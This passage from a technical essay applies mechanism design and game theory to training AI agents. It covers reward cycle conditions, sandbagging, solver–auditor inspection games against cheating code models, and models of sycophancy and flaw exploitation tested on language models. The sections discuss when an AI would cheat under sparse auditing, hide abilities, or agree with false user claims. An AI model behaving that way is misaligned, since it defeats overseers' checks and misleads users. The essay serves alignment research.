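r(a(sₖ)) + U(a(sₖ), sₖ) ≥ r(a(sₖ₊₁)) + U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ).

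When we add these inequalities round the cycle, every reward appears once on each side and cancels. What remains is the cycle condition.

For the other direction, we have to construct a reward. Draw an arrow from each signal s to each other signal s′, and label it with the agent's gain from switching:

w(s, s′) = U(a(s′), s) − U(a(s), s).

Let V(s) be the largest total along any path of arrows that starts at s, counting a path with no arrows as 0. This maximum exists because there are finitely many signals and, by the cycle condition, going round a cycle never adds to the total. The trainer gives a reward of V(s) for the action a(s) and prohibits every action that isn't a target. One possible path from s goes first to s′ and then follows the best path from there, so

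V(s) ≥ w(s, s′) + V(s′).

The reward must satisfy this inequality. If two signals require the same action, the arrows between them both have weight 0, so the construction gives that action a single reward.

Suppose an agent sends each bug report to team A, B or C. The agent sees which team the report belongs to, but the trainer sees only which team receives it. The table shows the agent's own gain from each choice, with one entry unspecified.

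| Report belongs to | Sent to A | Sent to B | Sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | x | −2 | 0 |

If x is 1, the agent gains 1 and loses 2 by swapping any two kinds of report, so no swap benefits it. But it gains 3 by sending A's reports to B, B's to C and C's to A, so no reward for the choice of team can make correct routing optimal. If x is −3, the agent loses 1 on the same cycle. The best paths from A, B and C then total 2, 1 and 0, and correct routing is optimal if these are the rewards for choosing each team.

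### Rochet's theorem

The economist Jean-Charles Rochet published the original condition in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). He calls a decision rule rationalizable if some set of prices can support it, a meaning unrelated to the rationalizable actions of Bernheim and Pearce. Rochet's agents are customers whose tastes the seller doesn't know. The seller asks whether any prices would lead each type of customer to choose the bundle of goods the seller wants that type to choose.

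The result extends Tyrrell Rockafellar's theorem about the slopes of convex functions, as Rochet explains in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (2024). *Credible Persuasion* (2022) relates the result to optimal transport, the study of the best way to match one set of things with another. Suitable prices exist exactly when no reshuffling of the bundles among the customers would raise their total payoff, which is the test that the reshuffled flags failed.

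Sometimes the cycle condition can be checked by comparing pairs of types. If customers can be ordered so that higher types always value an extra unit more, the condition requires only that higher types never get less. A similar simplification applies to an agent that is unsure whether a program is flawed. For each action, the relevant difference is the agent's own payoff if the program is flawed minus its payoff if the program is sound. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proves that the cycle condition holds exactly when the target action's difference never falls as the probability of a flaw rises. In the first example, the difference is −1 for flagging and 1 for clearing, so rewards on decisions can make that agent flag everything, clear everything, or flag only the programs it thinks are probably sound.

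### What the trainer can measure

Bergemann and colleagues classify rewards by how precisely the trainer can measure the agent's action and the state of the world. They allow rewards of any size, including outright prohibitions.

| | Truth unknown | Truth partly known | Truth known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action unseen | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards for reports that fit the evidence | Rewards for accurate reports of belief |
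| Action partly seen | Rewards for visible features of the action | Rewards for measured performance | Rewards for visible features that vary with the truth |
| Action seen exactly | One reward per action, whatever the truth | Rewards per action, adjusted to noisy evidence | A separate reward for every action in every state |

The flag-or-clear example is in the bottom row. It fails in the left column and succeeds in the right, where the trainer can prohibit every wrong decision and so doesn't need to know the agent's preferences.

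In the top right corner, the trainer can get the agent to report its beliefs honestly but can't control what it does. For example, the agent might report a probability p that a program is flawed, and lose (1 − p)² if the program is flawed and p² if it isn't. An agent that thinks the probability is 0.8 expects to lose 0.16 by reporting 0.8 and 0.2 by reporting 1. But if nobody sees its decision, it can report 0.8 and still approve the program.

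Most real checks belong in the middle column. As with the audit of careful work, weaker evidence requires larger rewards. Suppose a check correctly identifies flawed and sound programs with probability q, and the trainer rewards decisions that agree with it. To make the first agent sort correctly, the range of rewards must be at least 1/(2q − 1). This minimum is 1.25 for a check that is right 90 per cent of the time, 5 at 60 per cent and 50 at 51 per cent.

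Rahman's *Detecting Profitable Deviations* (2011) gives the general rule for evidence of this kind. If the possibilities are finite, a target is implementable exactly when every undetectable deviation is unprofitable. A deviation is undetectable if it leaves the joint frequencies of reports and evidence unchanged. The proof uses the minimax theorem, as the proof of Pearce's lemma did. For each detectable deviation, some payments deter it, and the theorem guarantees that a single set of payments deters them all.

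A company can move to the right-hand column during training by planting flaws, because it then knows the truth about each program. But the agent may treat unplanted flaws differently, which is the same problem as with the changed building.

### Preferences the trainer doesn't know

Now suppose the agent could be one of two types. The first gains 1 whenever it clears a program and the second gains 1 whenever it flags one, whether or not the program is flawed. If the trainer knew which type it had, it could offer the first a bonus of 1 for flagging, or the second a bonus of 1 for clearing. Either type would then be indifferent between the two decisions, so sorting programs correctly would be optimal, though tied with every other way of deciding.

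If the trainer has to ask each agent which one it is, each does better by claiming to be the other, because it then gets a bonus for what it already wants to do. Lying gives it 2 per program instead of 1. Adding a fixed payment to one of the reports doesn't help, because keeping both agents honest would require the payment for the first agent's report to be both at least 1 more and at least 1 less than the payment for the second's, which is impossible.

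Bergemann and colleagues therefore need a second cycle condition, this time over reports. Let G(t, t′) be the most that an agent of type t can expect if it claims to be type t′ and then acts as it likes, leaving out fixed payments. Every cycle of types whose false reports are possible must satisfy

Σ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

For the two agents the sum is (1 − 2) + (1 − 2) = −2. Letting the agent act as it likes after a false report covers agents that lie and then disobey. A policy is implementable with rewards on actions if the first condition holds for every type and the trainer can choose rewards that also satisfy the second. Rochet's theorem is the special case in which agents learn nothing after reporting, all have the same actions and can all imitate each other. A linear program can test any policy, but finding the best one is harder.

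A trainer that can only set limits faces a similar problem. Suppose the right amount to spend on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees this amount but wants to spend b more than the trainer does. Each loses the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount it wants. If the trainer knows b and b is at most 1/2, the best spending limit is 1 − b. If b is unknown, all agents are equally able, and no possible b exceeds 1 minus the square root of the average b², then no menu of permissions beats a single limit set at that value. When b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the limit is about 0.72. The trainer would like to give the more biased agent a tighter limit, but that agent wants a looser one.

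### Ability that an agent can hide but not fake

A model that can solve a problem can fail on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a model that can't solve it usually can't pretend that it can. Economists have studied this kind of one-sided evidence since 1986, when Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced partially verifiable information, as *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) recounts. Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI by assuming that one type of agent can imitate another if it can pass every test the other can pass.

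Under this assumption, if a strong agent can imitate a medium one, and a medium agent can imitate a weak one, the strong agent can also imitate the weak one. The trainer then loses nothing by considering only rules under which agents report truthfully. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), in the setting it studies, this simplification is valid exactly when imitation chains in this way, and without it, finding the best rule is NP-hard. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses the same one-sided structure for agents that report repeatedly, and notes that an agent's goals and beliefs need not be verifiable even when its abilities are.

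The trainer's problem is easier when imitation is one-sided. If the strong agent can imitate the weak one but not vice versa, no cycle of false reports includes them both, so the second cycle condition can fail only among agents of equal ability. The trainer can add a fixed reward for demonstrating the higher ability, which the weak agent can't collect, and make it large enough to outweigh whatever the strong agent would gain by hiding that ability.

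A trainer that can only set limits cannot offer such a reward. Suppose two agents differ in the largest purchase they can make.

| Agent | Largest possible purchase | Extra amount it wants to spend | Best limit if the trainer knew the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Stronger | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The stronger agent would deliberately fail the test to get the looser limit. If the two agents are equally likely, the trainer does best to set a limit of 0.7 for both, so the test makes no difference. If the trainer could also reward passing, a reward of about 0.06 would be enough to make the stronger agent accept the limit of 0.6.

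Bergemann and colleagues prove that if bias rises with ability, testing agents is no better than giving them all the same limit. If bias falls with ability, the trainer does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias, because stronger agents get looser limits and so have no reason to hide their ability.

The assumption that ability can't be faked depends on the test. A model that had memorised the answers could pass without having the ability, so a reward for passing could also go to weak agents. Bergemann and colleagues also mention work that reveals hidden abilities by adding a little noise to a model, which would reduce what a strong agent can hide.

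### Do language models have stable preferences?

The cycle conditions require the agent's own payoff to be a fixed function. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a model's preferences may be just a compact description of its consistent choices, and they don't insist that models literally want things. They cite evidence that larger models choose more consistently, but accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt.

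Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, show how large that dependence can be. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five language models, asking the same questions within different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47.

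Changing the size of the agent's payoffs matters less than changing their order. If the stake in the flag-or-clear example rose from 1 to 2.47, a reward of 2 for correct decisions would fail but a reward of 3 would work. If the order changes, every reward that ignores the context can fail. For example, an agent might be easy to steer when it writes reports for engineers but prefer to reverse its decisions when it writes for the public. The context is then part of what the agent sees, and the cycle condition has to hold across contexts as well as within them.

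Even consistent choices may not show what drives a model's behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted preference rankings to seven models, and the rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text was selected as the best. Judges preferred the texts written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were instead urged to do well, judges preferred their texts 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could improve and the judges could detect it.

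This is good evidence against treating preferences measured by questionnaire as the payoffs in the theory. It is weaker evidence about training, because Zhou and Ackerman promised outcomes in a prompt and didn't change the models. *alignment as equilibrium design*, a post about training models with audits and penalties, describes incentives in training as selection pressure on policies.

The penalty for departing from a reference model can be treated as the agent's "own payoff", one that is exactly defined and doesn't require the agent to want anything. Suppose the reference model flags 27 per cent of flawed programs and 73 per cent of sound ones. Under the exponential formula, a reward that depends only on whether the model flags a program multiplies the odds of flagging by the same factor for flawed and sound programs. With a penalty strength of 1, a reward of 1 for flagging raises the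 rates to 50 and 88 per cent. No such reward can make the model flag flawed programs more often than sound ones, whatever the penalty strength.

### Unlimited rewards and tied optima

Rewards in the model of Bergemann and colleagues can be as large as necessary. In practice, trainers often keep scores within a fixed range, and a long chain of temptations can require a wider one. In the bug-report example with x = −3, the agent never gains more than 1 from a wrong choice, but the rewards must span a range of 2, because A's reward must exceed B's by 1 and B's must exceed C's by 1. A similar chain of ten teams would require a range of 9.

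Sometimes no finite range of payments is enough. In one of Rahman's examples, an agent's type t is a number between 0 and 1. The agent gains t by pretending to be type 0, but the lie changes the probabilities of the trainer's evidence by only t². Deterring the lie requires payments of at least 1/t, which grow without limit as t approaches 0, so no payment rule deters every type from lying.

The theory also assumes that reward adds to the agent's own payoff. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (2024) extends the cycle condition to agents for whom reward doesn't add this way, such as people who value extra money less as they get richer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests the additive form on language models that read about a person's tastes and then judge offers on that person's behalf. It finds that no single stable utility fits their answers. Because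 the test is about how well models represent other people's preferences, it is only indirect evidence about the models' own.

Finally, "implementable" here means only weakly elicitable, which requires at least one optimal policy to be acceptable. When the agent that likes clearing programs gets a bonus of 1 for flagging, sorting correctly is optimal, but so are sorting at random and getting every program wrong. Bergemann and colleagues leave the stronger requirement, that every optimal policy be acceptable, to later work.

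For a single agent of known type, the proof of the cycle condition shows that the trainer can make the target strictly better than any other choice if every cycle that involves different actions has a total strictly above zero. The trainer can then use the excess to widen the gaps between rewards. In the bug-report example with x = −3, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 leave the agent indifferent between sending A's reports to A and sending them to B. Rewards of 2.4, 1.2 and 0 make correct routing the only optimal policy.

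## Iterated elimination, several learners and false beliefs

So far only one agent has responded to the rewards. A company may also use rewards to train a second model to check the first one's work. Whether the first model gets more reward by cheating then depends on how often the checker inspects its work, and whether the checker gets more reward by inspecting depends on how often the first model cheats.

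### Removing actions in rounds

Iterated elimination handles this kind of mutual dependence. In the first round, we remove every action that is never a best response. In each later round, we remove every remaining action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. We stop when a round removes nothing. The remaining actions are called rationalizable.

By Pearce's lemma, we can instead remove strictly dominated actions in each round, as long as players may hold correlated beliefs. *Iterated Dominance and Rationalizability* (Battigalli, 2026) shows that in finite games the two procedures give the same result, and that the order in which we remove dominated actions doesn't matter.

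In one of Battigalli's examples, two firms each choose an output of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The price is 7 minus their total output, and each unit costs slightly less than 1 to make, which avoids ties. An output of 1 always earns more than 0, and 3 always earns more than 4, so the first round eliminates 0 and 4. Once neither firm will produce 4, an output of 2 always earns more than 1, so the second round eliminates 1. That leaves 2 and 3, and 2 earns more whichever of them the other firm chooses, so both firms produce 2.

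Each round relies on a further assumption about the firms' reasoning. A firm avoids 4 because it maximises its own profit. It avoids 1 because it also believes that the other firm maximises profit, and it avoids 3 because it also believes that the other firm holds the same belief about it. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* gives the general result that, in finite games, the rationalizable actions are exactly those consistent with "rationality and common belief in rationality". The players must also know each other's payoffs, but their beliefs about what the others will do can still be wrong.

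### An inspection game

Suppose a solver writes code and an auditor decides whether to inspect it. The solver can work honestly or cheat. In each cell, the first number is the solver's payoff and the second is the auditor's.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor skips |
|---|---|---|
| Solver works honestly | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Solver cheats | −3, 3 | 3, −2 |

No action is dominated. Cheating is a best response for a solver that expects the auditor to skip inspection, and skipping is a best response for an auditor that expects honest work. Honest work is a best response for a solver that expects inspection, and inspection is a best response for an auditor that expects cheating. All four actions are rationalizable because each is a best response to a belief that involves only surviving actions.

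A Nash equilibrium gives a sharper prediction because it requires each player to respond optimally to the other's actual behaviour. If the auditor inspects with probability q, cheating earns 3 − 6q on average, which equals the 2 earned by honest work when q is 1/6. If the solver cheats with probability c, inspecting earns 4c − 1 and skipping earns −2c, which are equal when c is also 1/6. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the solver cheats one time in six and the auditor inspects one time in six.

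Heavier punishment doesn't reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If a caught solver gets −9 instead of −3, the auditor needs to inspect only one time in twelve to keep the solver indifferent. The solver still cheats one time in six, because that rate depends on the auditor's payoffs. Rewarding the auditor for catches lowers the rate, but slowly. An extra 2 per catch brings it down to one in eight, and an extra 14 to one in twenty.

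Adding 2 to the auditor's reward for every inspection, whatever it finds, has a much larger effect. Inspecting then earns 1 against honest work and 5 against cheating, while skipping earns 0 and −2. Inspecting strictly dominates skipping, so the first round eliminates skipping. The second round eliminates cheating, because when the auditor inspects, the solver earns 2 for honest work and −3 for cheating.

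With a bonus of 0.5, the equilibrium cheating rate is one in twelve. With a bonus of exactly 1, no equilibrium includes any cheating, but cheating is still rationalizable, because an auditor certain that the work is honest is indifferent between inspecting and skipping. A solver can therefore believe that the auditor will skip, and cheat. With any bonus above 1, cheating is no longer rationalizable.

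However, the auditor now inspects everything. If inspections are expensive, the company would do better to review a random fifth of the work itself. Cheating then earns at most 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, whatever the auditor does, so honest work dominates it in the first round. The solver also no longer needs to know what the auditor earns.

### Training the solver and the auditor together

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use a game of this form to design training for language models. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment.

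In their model, the solver gets r_A unless an audit catches it misbehaving, in which case it gets r_M. It also gains Ω from misbehaving, for example because earlier training favoured persuasive wrong answers. The auditor gains r_catch for a catch, loses r_fp for a false alarm and pays r_audit for every audit. In the mixed equilibrium,

honest rate = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp), and audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

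Our solver's payoffs correspond to r_A = 2, r_M = −4 and Ω = 1, which gives the audit rate of 1/6. The auditor chooses as it would if r_catch were 5, r_fp were 1 and auditing carried no penalty of its own, which gives an honest rate of 5/6.

The model has no equilibrium in which each player always takes the same action, and learning doesn't generally lead to the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training, aiming to keep the solver honest while the auditor rarely has to act. They tested this on two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver either writes a program or abstains. The auditor then either writes a test that it expects the program to fail or lets the program pass.

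In each of 80 rounds, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, and the company's training algorithm updates first the solver and then the auditor. The controller scores the result on a separate scale, which gives 1 for a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error. It then more often picks reward sets that have scored well recently, while still trying the others.

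| Training method | Wrong programs as a share of all responses, after training |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default set | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, correct or incorrect only | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Training with changing rewards cut the share by more than half, from 61.9 per cent. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, 56.8 per cent of the responses were wrong programs, compared with 84 per cent under the simpler of the two fixed rewards.

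Part of this improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved fewer problems than the model trained with simple fixed rewards. It abstained so often that it scored lower than the untrained model on the company's own scale. But the programs it wrote were more often correct, so it was not abstaining at random.

Each method had only one training run, so the evidence for comparing them is weak. The experiment also doesn't show that changing the rewards worked by stopping the players from circling the equilibrium. The controller might have helped in some other way, such as by finding a good order for teaching different skills. Researchers could test this directly by holding the rewards constant after a successful run, continuing training and checking whether cheating returned.

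Agarwal and colleagues also analyse two features that could make fixed rewards work better, one of which is honest error. Suppose one honest program in ten contains a mistake that earns the auditor as much as a cheat does. In our game, an extra reward of more than 4 for each catch makes inspection worthwhile even when the solver never cheats, so cheating is eliminated in the second round.

The other feature is random review by a judge. The judge reviews every program the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the auditor flags nothing and the judge is always right, our solver stays honest as long as the judge reviews more than one program in six. If the judge instead condemns 60 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest work, the share must be more than one in three. Random review can still fail if the auditor flags honest programs more often than cheats, because the reviews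 triggered by flags then fall mainly on honest work.

### Whether learning removes dominated actions

The solver and auditor in these experiments don't need to reason about each other. If the auditor learns to inspect everything, the solver will learn from experience that cheating loses reward, whether or not it understands why. Experience could therefore lead them to drop the same strategies that iterated elimination removes, depending on the learning rule.

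The best-understood rule is the replicator dynamic, which comes from models of natural selection. Each action's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. For any two actions i and j with shares x and payoffs F, the average cancels:

rate of change of log(xᵢ / xⱼ) = Fᵢ − Fⱼ.

If j always earns at least δ more than i, the ratio of i's share to j's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt), so i disappears. The same method works when only a mixture dominates an action. In the earlier game with m = 1, a coin toss between T and B always earns 0.5 more than M. The average of the logarithms of T's and B's shares, minus the logarithm of M's share, therefore grows at a rate of 0.5, so M disappears.

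Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull proved in 1996 that this extends to every round of elimination, for a class of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) points out that the proof doesn't establish how long elimination takes.

The inspection game illustrates this result and its limits. Without the bonus, the log-odds of cheating change at the rate 1 − 6q and the log-odds of inspection at the rate 6c − 1. Cheating and inspection then cycle around the equilibrium forever. Cheating rises while inspection is rare, which makes inspection rise, and then cheating falls and inspection falls after it. With the bonus of 2, the log-odds of inspection change at the rate 6c + 1. This is always at least 1, so inspection spreads until it is nearly universal and cheating dies out. If inspection starts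 out rare, cheating becomes more common until the auditor inspects more than one program in six, and only then starts to fall. An auditor that never inspects at the start never learns to, because the replicator dynamic can't increase a share of zero.

### How dominated actions survive

Dominated actions can survive under other learning rules. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, explain Hofbauer and William Sandholm's result that for every learning rule meeting four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated action survives. The conditions are that an unused action starts to appear when it is a best response, behaviour changes smoothly with payoffs and each action's current share, behaviour comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and actions with higher payoffs tend to become more common.

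This happens because these rules favour rare actions. If an unused best response must appear, its growth relative to its own share is at first infinite. Because the rules are smooth, a very rare action that is nearly a best response must also grow very quickly relative to its share. Suppose we add to rock, paper, scissors a second version of scissors that always earns slightly less than the original. If play keeps cycling, both versions of scissors become attractive from time to time. The worse version is rarer, so it can grow faster in proportion to its size and regain the share it lost during the rest of the cycle.

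Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that an action that always earns less than another can also survive when agents only copy one another. For example, suppose there are two actions, and each agent occasionally looks at three others, lists the different actions it sees and considers one from the list at random. Agents then consider an action with a 10 per cent share about 14 per cent of the time. If one action always earns less, and its users are therefore 10 per cent more likely to abandon it than users of the other, it still settles at a share of about 40 per cent.

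Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated actions can also survive under a rule that favours common actions, which may be the more relevant case for language models. In Geodesic's model from the first section, an agent that rarely cheats at the start learns honest work first and switches to cheating only later, although cheating earns more. If other agents are learning too, they may change their behaviour before the switch. The theorem concerns imitation, so it doesn't establish what this kind of training does in games.

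### No regret isn't enough

Many learning algorithms have a different guarantee, called no regret. Over time, the learner's average payoff is at least as high as any single fixed action would have given against the same play by the others. If all players have no regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player could gain by switching to a single fixed action.

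Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed in 2013 that such an equilibrium can consist entirely of dominated actions. For example, suppose two agents each save a file in format A or B, and both receive a reward of 1 if the formats match. Each can also save the file wastefully, which lowers its reward by 0.1 and has no benefit, so it is strictly dominated. Suppose the agents both use format A half the time and both use format B the other half, always saving wastefully. Each receives 0.9. An agent that instead always saved in the same format without waste would receive only 0.5, because the formats would match only half the time. So neither agent has any regret, although both always use dominated actions.

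The guarantee can be strengthened by also comparing the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. This rules out the wasteful pattern, since saving without waste would gain 0.1 every time. But the stronger guarantee holds only approximately after a finite time. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that play approximately meeting this guarantee can still consist entirely of actions that iterated elimination removes, unless the approximation is extremely close. The required precision grows exponentially with the number of actions.

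*Uncoupled Bandit Learning towards Rationalizability* (2021) identifies one cause of slow elimination. No-regret algorithms evaluate an action by its whole history, so an action that did well against behaviour the other learners have since abandoned keeps its good record for a long time. This delays the next round of elimination.

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this by ignoring old behaviour. It starts with any action for each player. In every round, each player tries all its actions against the others' latest choices and switches to the best one. If the others' choices survive three rounds of elimination, a best response to them survives at least four. After as many rounds as full elimination takes, every player's action is therefore rationalizable, up to a small error from noisy payoffs.

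In the inspection game with the bonus, suppose the solver starts by cheating and the auditor by skipping. After one round the solver still cheats but the auditor inspects, and after two rounds the solver works honestly. Without the bonus, the same procedure cycles through all four combinations forever. This is consistent with the guarantee, because all four actions are rationalizable. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the procedure with a no-regret method to find equilibria that use only rationalizable actions.

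The number of trials needed to find some rationalizable behaviour grows roughly in proportion to the number of players, actions and rounds. Deciding whether one particular action is rationalizable can be much harder. With ten players who have ten actions each, it may require checking up to a billion combinations of the others' actions. A trainer can therefore find some rationalizable behaviour with relatively few trials without being able to tell whether a particular dangerous behaviour is rationalizable too. Even this search requires each player to try every action while the others keep theirs fixed, which nobody could do with all the possible outputs of a language model.

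### When the environment predicts the policy

An auditor that has seen a solver's record may adjust its inspections before the solver acts. The solver's reward then depends on its policy as well as its action. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They give the example of driverless cars, which human drivers may cut off more often once they know the cars drive cautiously.

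The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle. In the paper's version, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that contains 5. The closed box contains 10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not the result of any random choice. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the closed one. But an agent that always takes both earns 5, while one that always takes only the closed box earns 10.

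Bell and colleagues analyse value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available given how the environment responds to the policy. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can't settle on taking one box, even though that earns more. If it stops exploring, it can settle on taking one box, because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

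Now suppose a company predicts the solver's cheating rate c and inspects at the same rate. Honest work earns 2 and cheating earns 3 − 6c, so the policy's average payoff is 2 + c − 6c². The solver would earn most by cheating one time in twelve, which gives about 2.04. But at that rate cheating earns 2.5, more than honest work, so a value-based learner would cheat more. The only ratifiable policy is to cheat one time in six, so the learner would cheat at twice the rate that maximizes its reward and earn exactly 2.

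How a learner explores can change this result. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the best average so far, except on a small share of tries, when it picks at random. While it works honestly, its few random cheats earn nearly 3 each and gradually raise the average for cheating above 2. It then switches to cheating, the company inspects almost everything, and the next cheat earns about −3, which pushes the average back down. Making up for each such loss takes about five random cheats, so the learner cheats only slightly more often than it explores. Its policy never converges, but the learner is honest almost all the time.

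Bell and colleagues prove that in some environments even learners that shift gradually between actions never settle on a policy. They study simple value-based methods and leave policy-gradient methods, the kind Agarwal and colleagues used on their coding models, to later work.

### Agents with a wrong model of the world

The players considered so far may hold wrong beliefs about each other, but they could learn the truth. An agent might instead be unable to represent the truth. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) for such agents, and later extended it to Berk-Nash rationalizability.

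The agent considers a fixed set of models of the world, which may not include the right one. It comes to believe whichever models best fit the data its own actions produce, then takes the best action according to those models. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if always taking it produces data that justify continuing to take it.

To find the Berk-Nash rationalizable actions, we again start with all the agent's actions and remove some in each round. An action survives a round if it is optimal under some belief that fits the data from some mixture of the remaining actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, under suitable conditions, every action a Bayesian learner keeps returning to survives every round. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) covers learners that never settle on one action. If the share of time they spend on each action converges, those shares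 form a Berk-Nash equilibrium, provided that models that fit equally well make the same predictions about the actions the learners take.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. In its model of sycophancy, a user states something false, and the agent can agree with the user or correct them. The agent's goal is approval, but it wrongly assumes that the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to 100 per cent, so that if users usually approve of one, they must rarely approve of the other.

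Suppose users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and correction 90 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees gets 60 per cent approval, concludes that correcting would get only 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects gets 90 per cent approval and keeps correcting. The table compares this kind of agent with one that learns each approval rate separately.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with the wrong model | Agent that learns each rate |
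|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | May do either indefinitely | Corrects |
| 20% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Corrects |
| 40% | 60% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |

In the second row, an agent that always agrees sees 20 per cent approval and concludes that correcting would get 80 per cent. When it tries correcting, it sees 40 per cent and concludes that agreeing would get 60 per cent. Correcting is the only Berk-Nash rationalizable action when it gets more than 50 per cent approval and agreeing gets less than 50 per cent, so it isn't enough for correcting to get more approval than agreeing.

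The trainer can still fix the problem in the first row by changing the data or the reward. If the agent had to correct users more than a fifth of the time, it would see enough approval for correction to prefer correcting them. Lowering the approval for agreement from 60 to 40 per cent would also work. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement, so that part of the paper adds an interpretation but no separate evidence.

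### Does the size of the reward matter?

Their model of deception supports a stronger claim. An agent can report a security flaw honestly, for a reward of 10, or exploit it, which earns 100 if undetected and −100 if caught. Honesty is better if the chance of being caught is above 45 per cent. But the agent's beliefs about this chance are limited to a certain range.

If the whole range is below 45 per cent, the agent always exploits the flaw, however often it is caught. If the whole range is above 45 per cent, it is always honest. If the range spans 45 per cent and the true chance is above that, honesty is an equilibrium because an honest agent never collects evidence about the risk. Exploiting the flaw is still rationalizable, since an agent that has never tried it may be optimistic about the risk. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on what the agent is able to believe, not on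 the size of the reward or penalty.

The model supports this conclusion for the true chance of being caught, but not for the size of the penalty. The 45 per cent threshold comes from the payoffs:

threshold = (gain from success − honest reward) / (gain from success − payoff if caught) = 90/200.

Suppose the agent can't believe that the risk is above 10 per cent. If it is often caught, it will settle on 10 per cent as the best fit. A penalty of 100 doesn't deter it, but any penalty above 800 does, because the agent then expects exploiting the flaw to earn less than 10 on average. If its highest possible estimate is 1 per cent, the penalty must exceed 8,900. A large enough penalty will deter any agent except one that is certain it will never be caught.

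The safety of a pessimistic agent depends on payoffs in the same way. An agent that always believes the risk is at least 90 per cent stays honest when success earns 100, but it could exploit the flaw if success earned more than 1,000. Xu and colleagues propose building pessimism into AI systems, for example through a separate module whose risk estimate can't fall below some minimum. A designer would have to set that minimum based on the largest possible gain.

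### What the experiments tested

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without training any of them. Each language model chose between two actions 50 times in a row, and its prompt showed the results of its last ten choices.

In the sycophancy test, the models had to maximise a "user satisfaction score" while users made claims such as that the earth is flat. The test covered 100 combinations of approval rates for correction and agreement. The models almost always corrected users when correction was usually approved and agreement usually wasn't, and almost always agreed in the opposite case. When both rates were high, results varied widely. When both were low, the models switched most often.

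This matches the predicted pattern, but a simpler explanation also fits. A model that repeats a choice after approval and changes it after disapproval would switch often when both approval rates are low. When both are high, it would often keep choosing whichever action it started with. Neither behaviour requires a belief about how the two rates are related. To separate the explanations, researchers could show a model many results for one action and then ask it to predict the results of the other.

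In the deception test, the researchers set the models' beliefs through the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that it was a hacker and believed the risk of being caught was below 10 per cent, adding "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when it was almost certain to be caught. A pessimistic agent, told that the risk was above 90 per cent and that safety was its highest priority, almost never exploited the flaw, even when there was no risk. An agent told to keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent fell in between, and exploited the flaw less as the risk rose.

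The models followed their instructions despite contrary evidence, but this doesn't show that models acquire such fixed beliefs in training, or that further training couldn't change them. The payoffs never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether a larger penalty would have deterred the overconfident agent.

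## Whether training alone can exclude a dangerous behaviour

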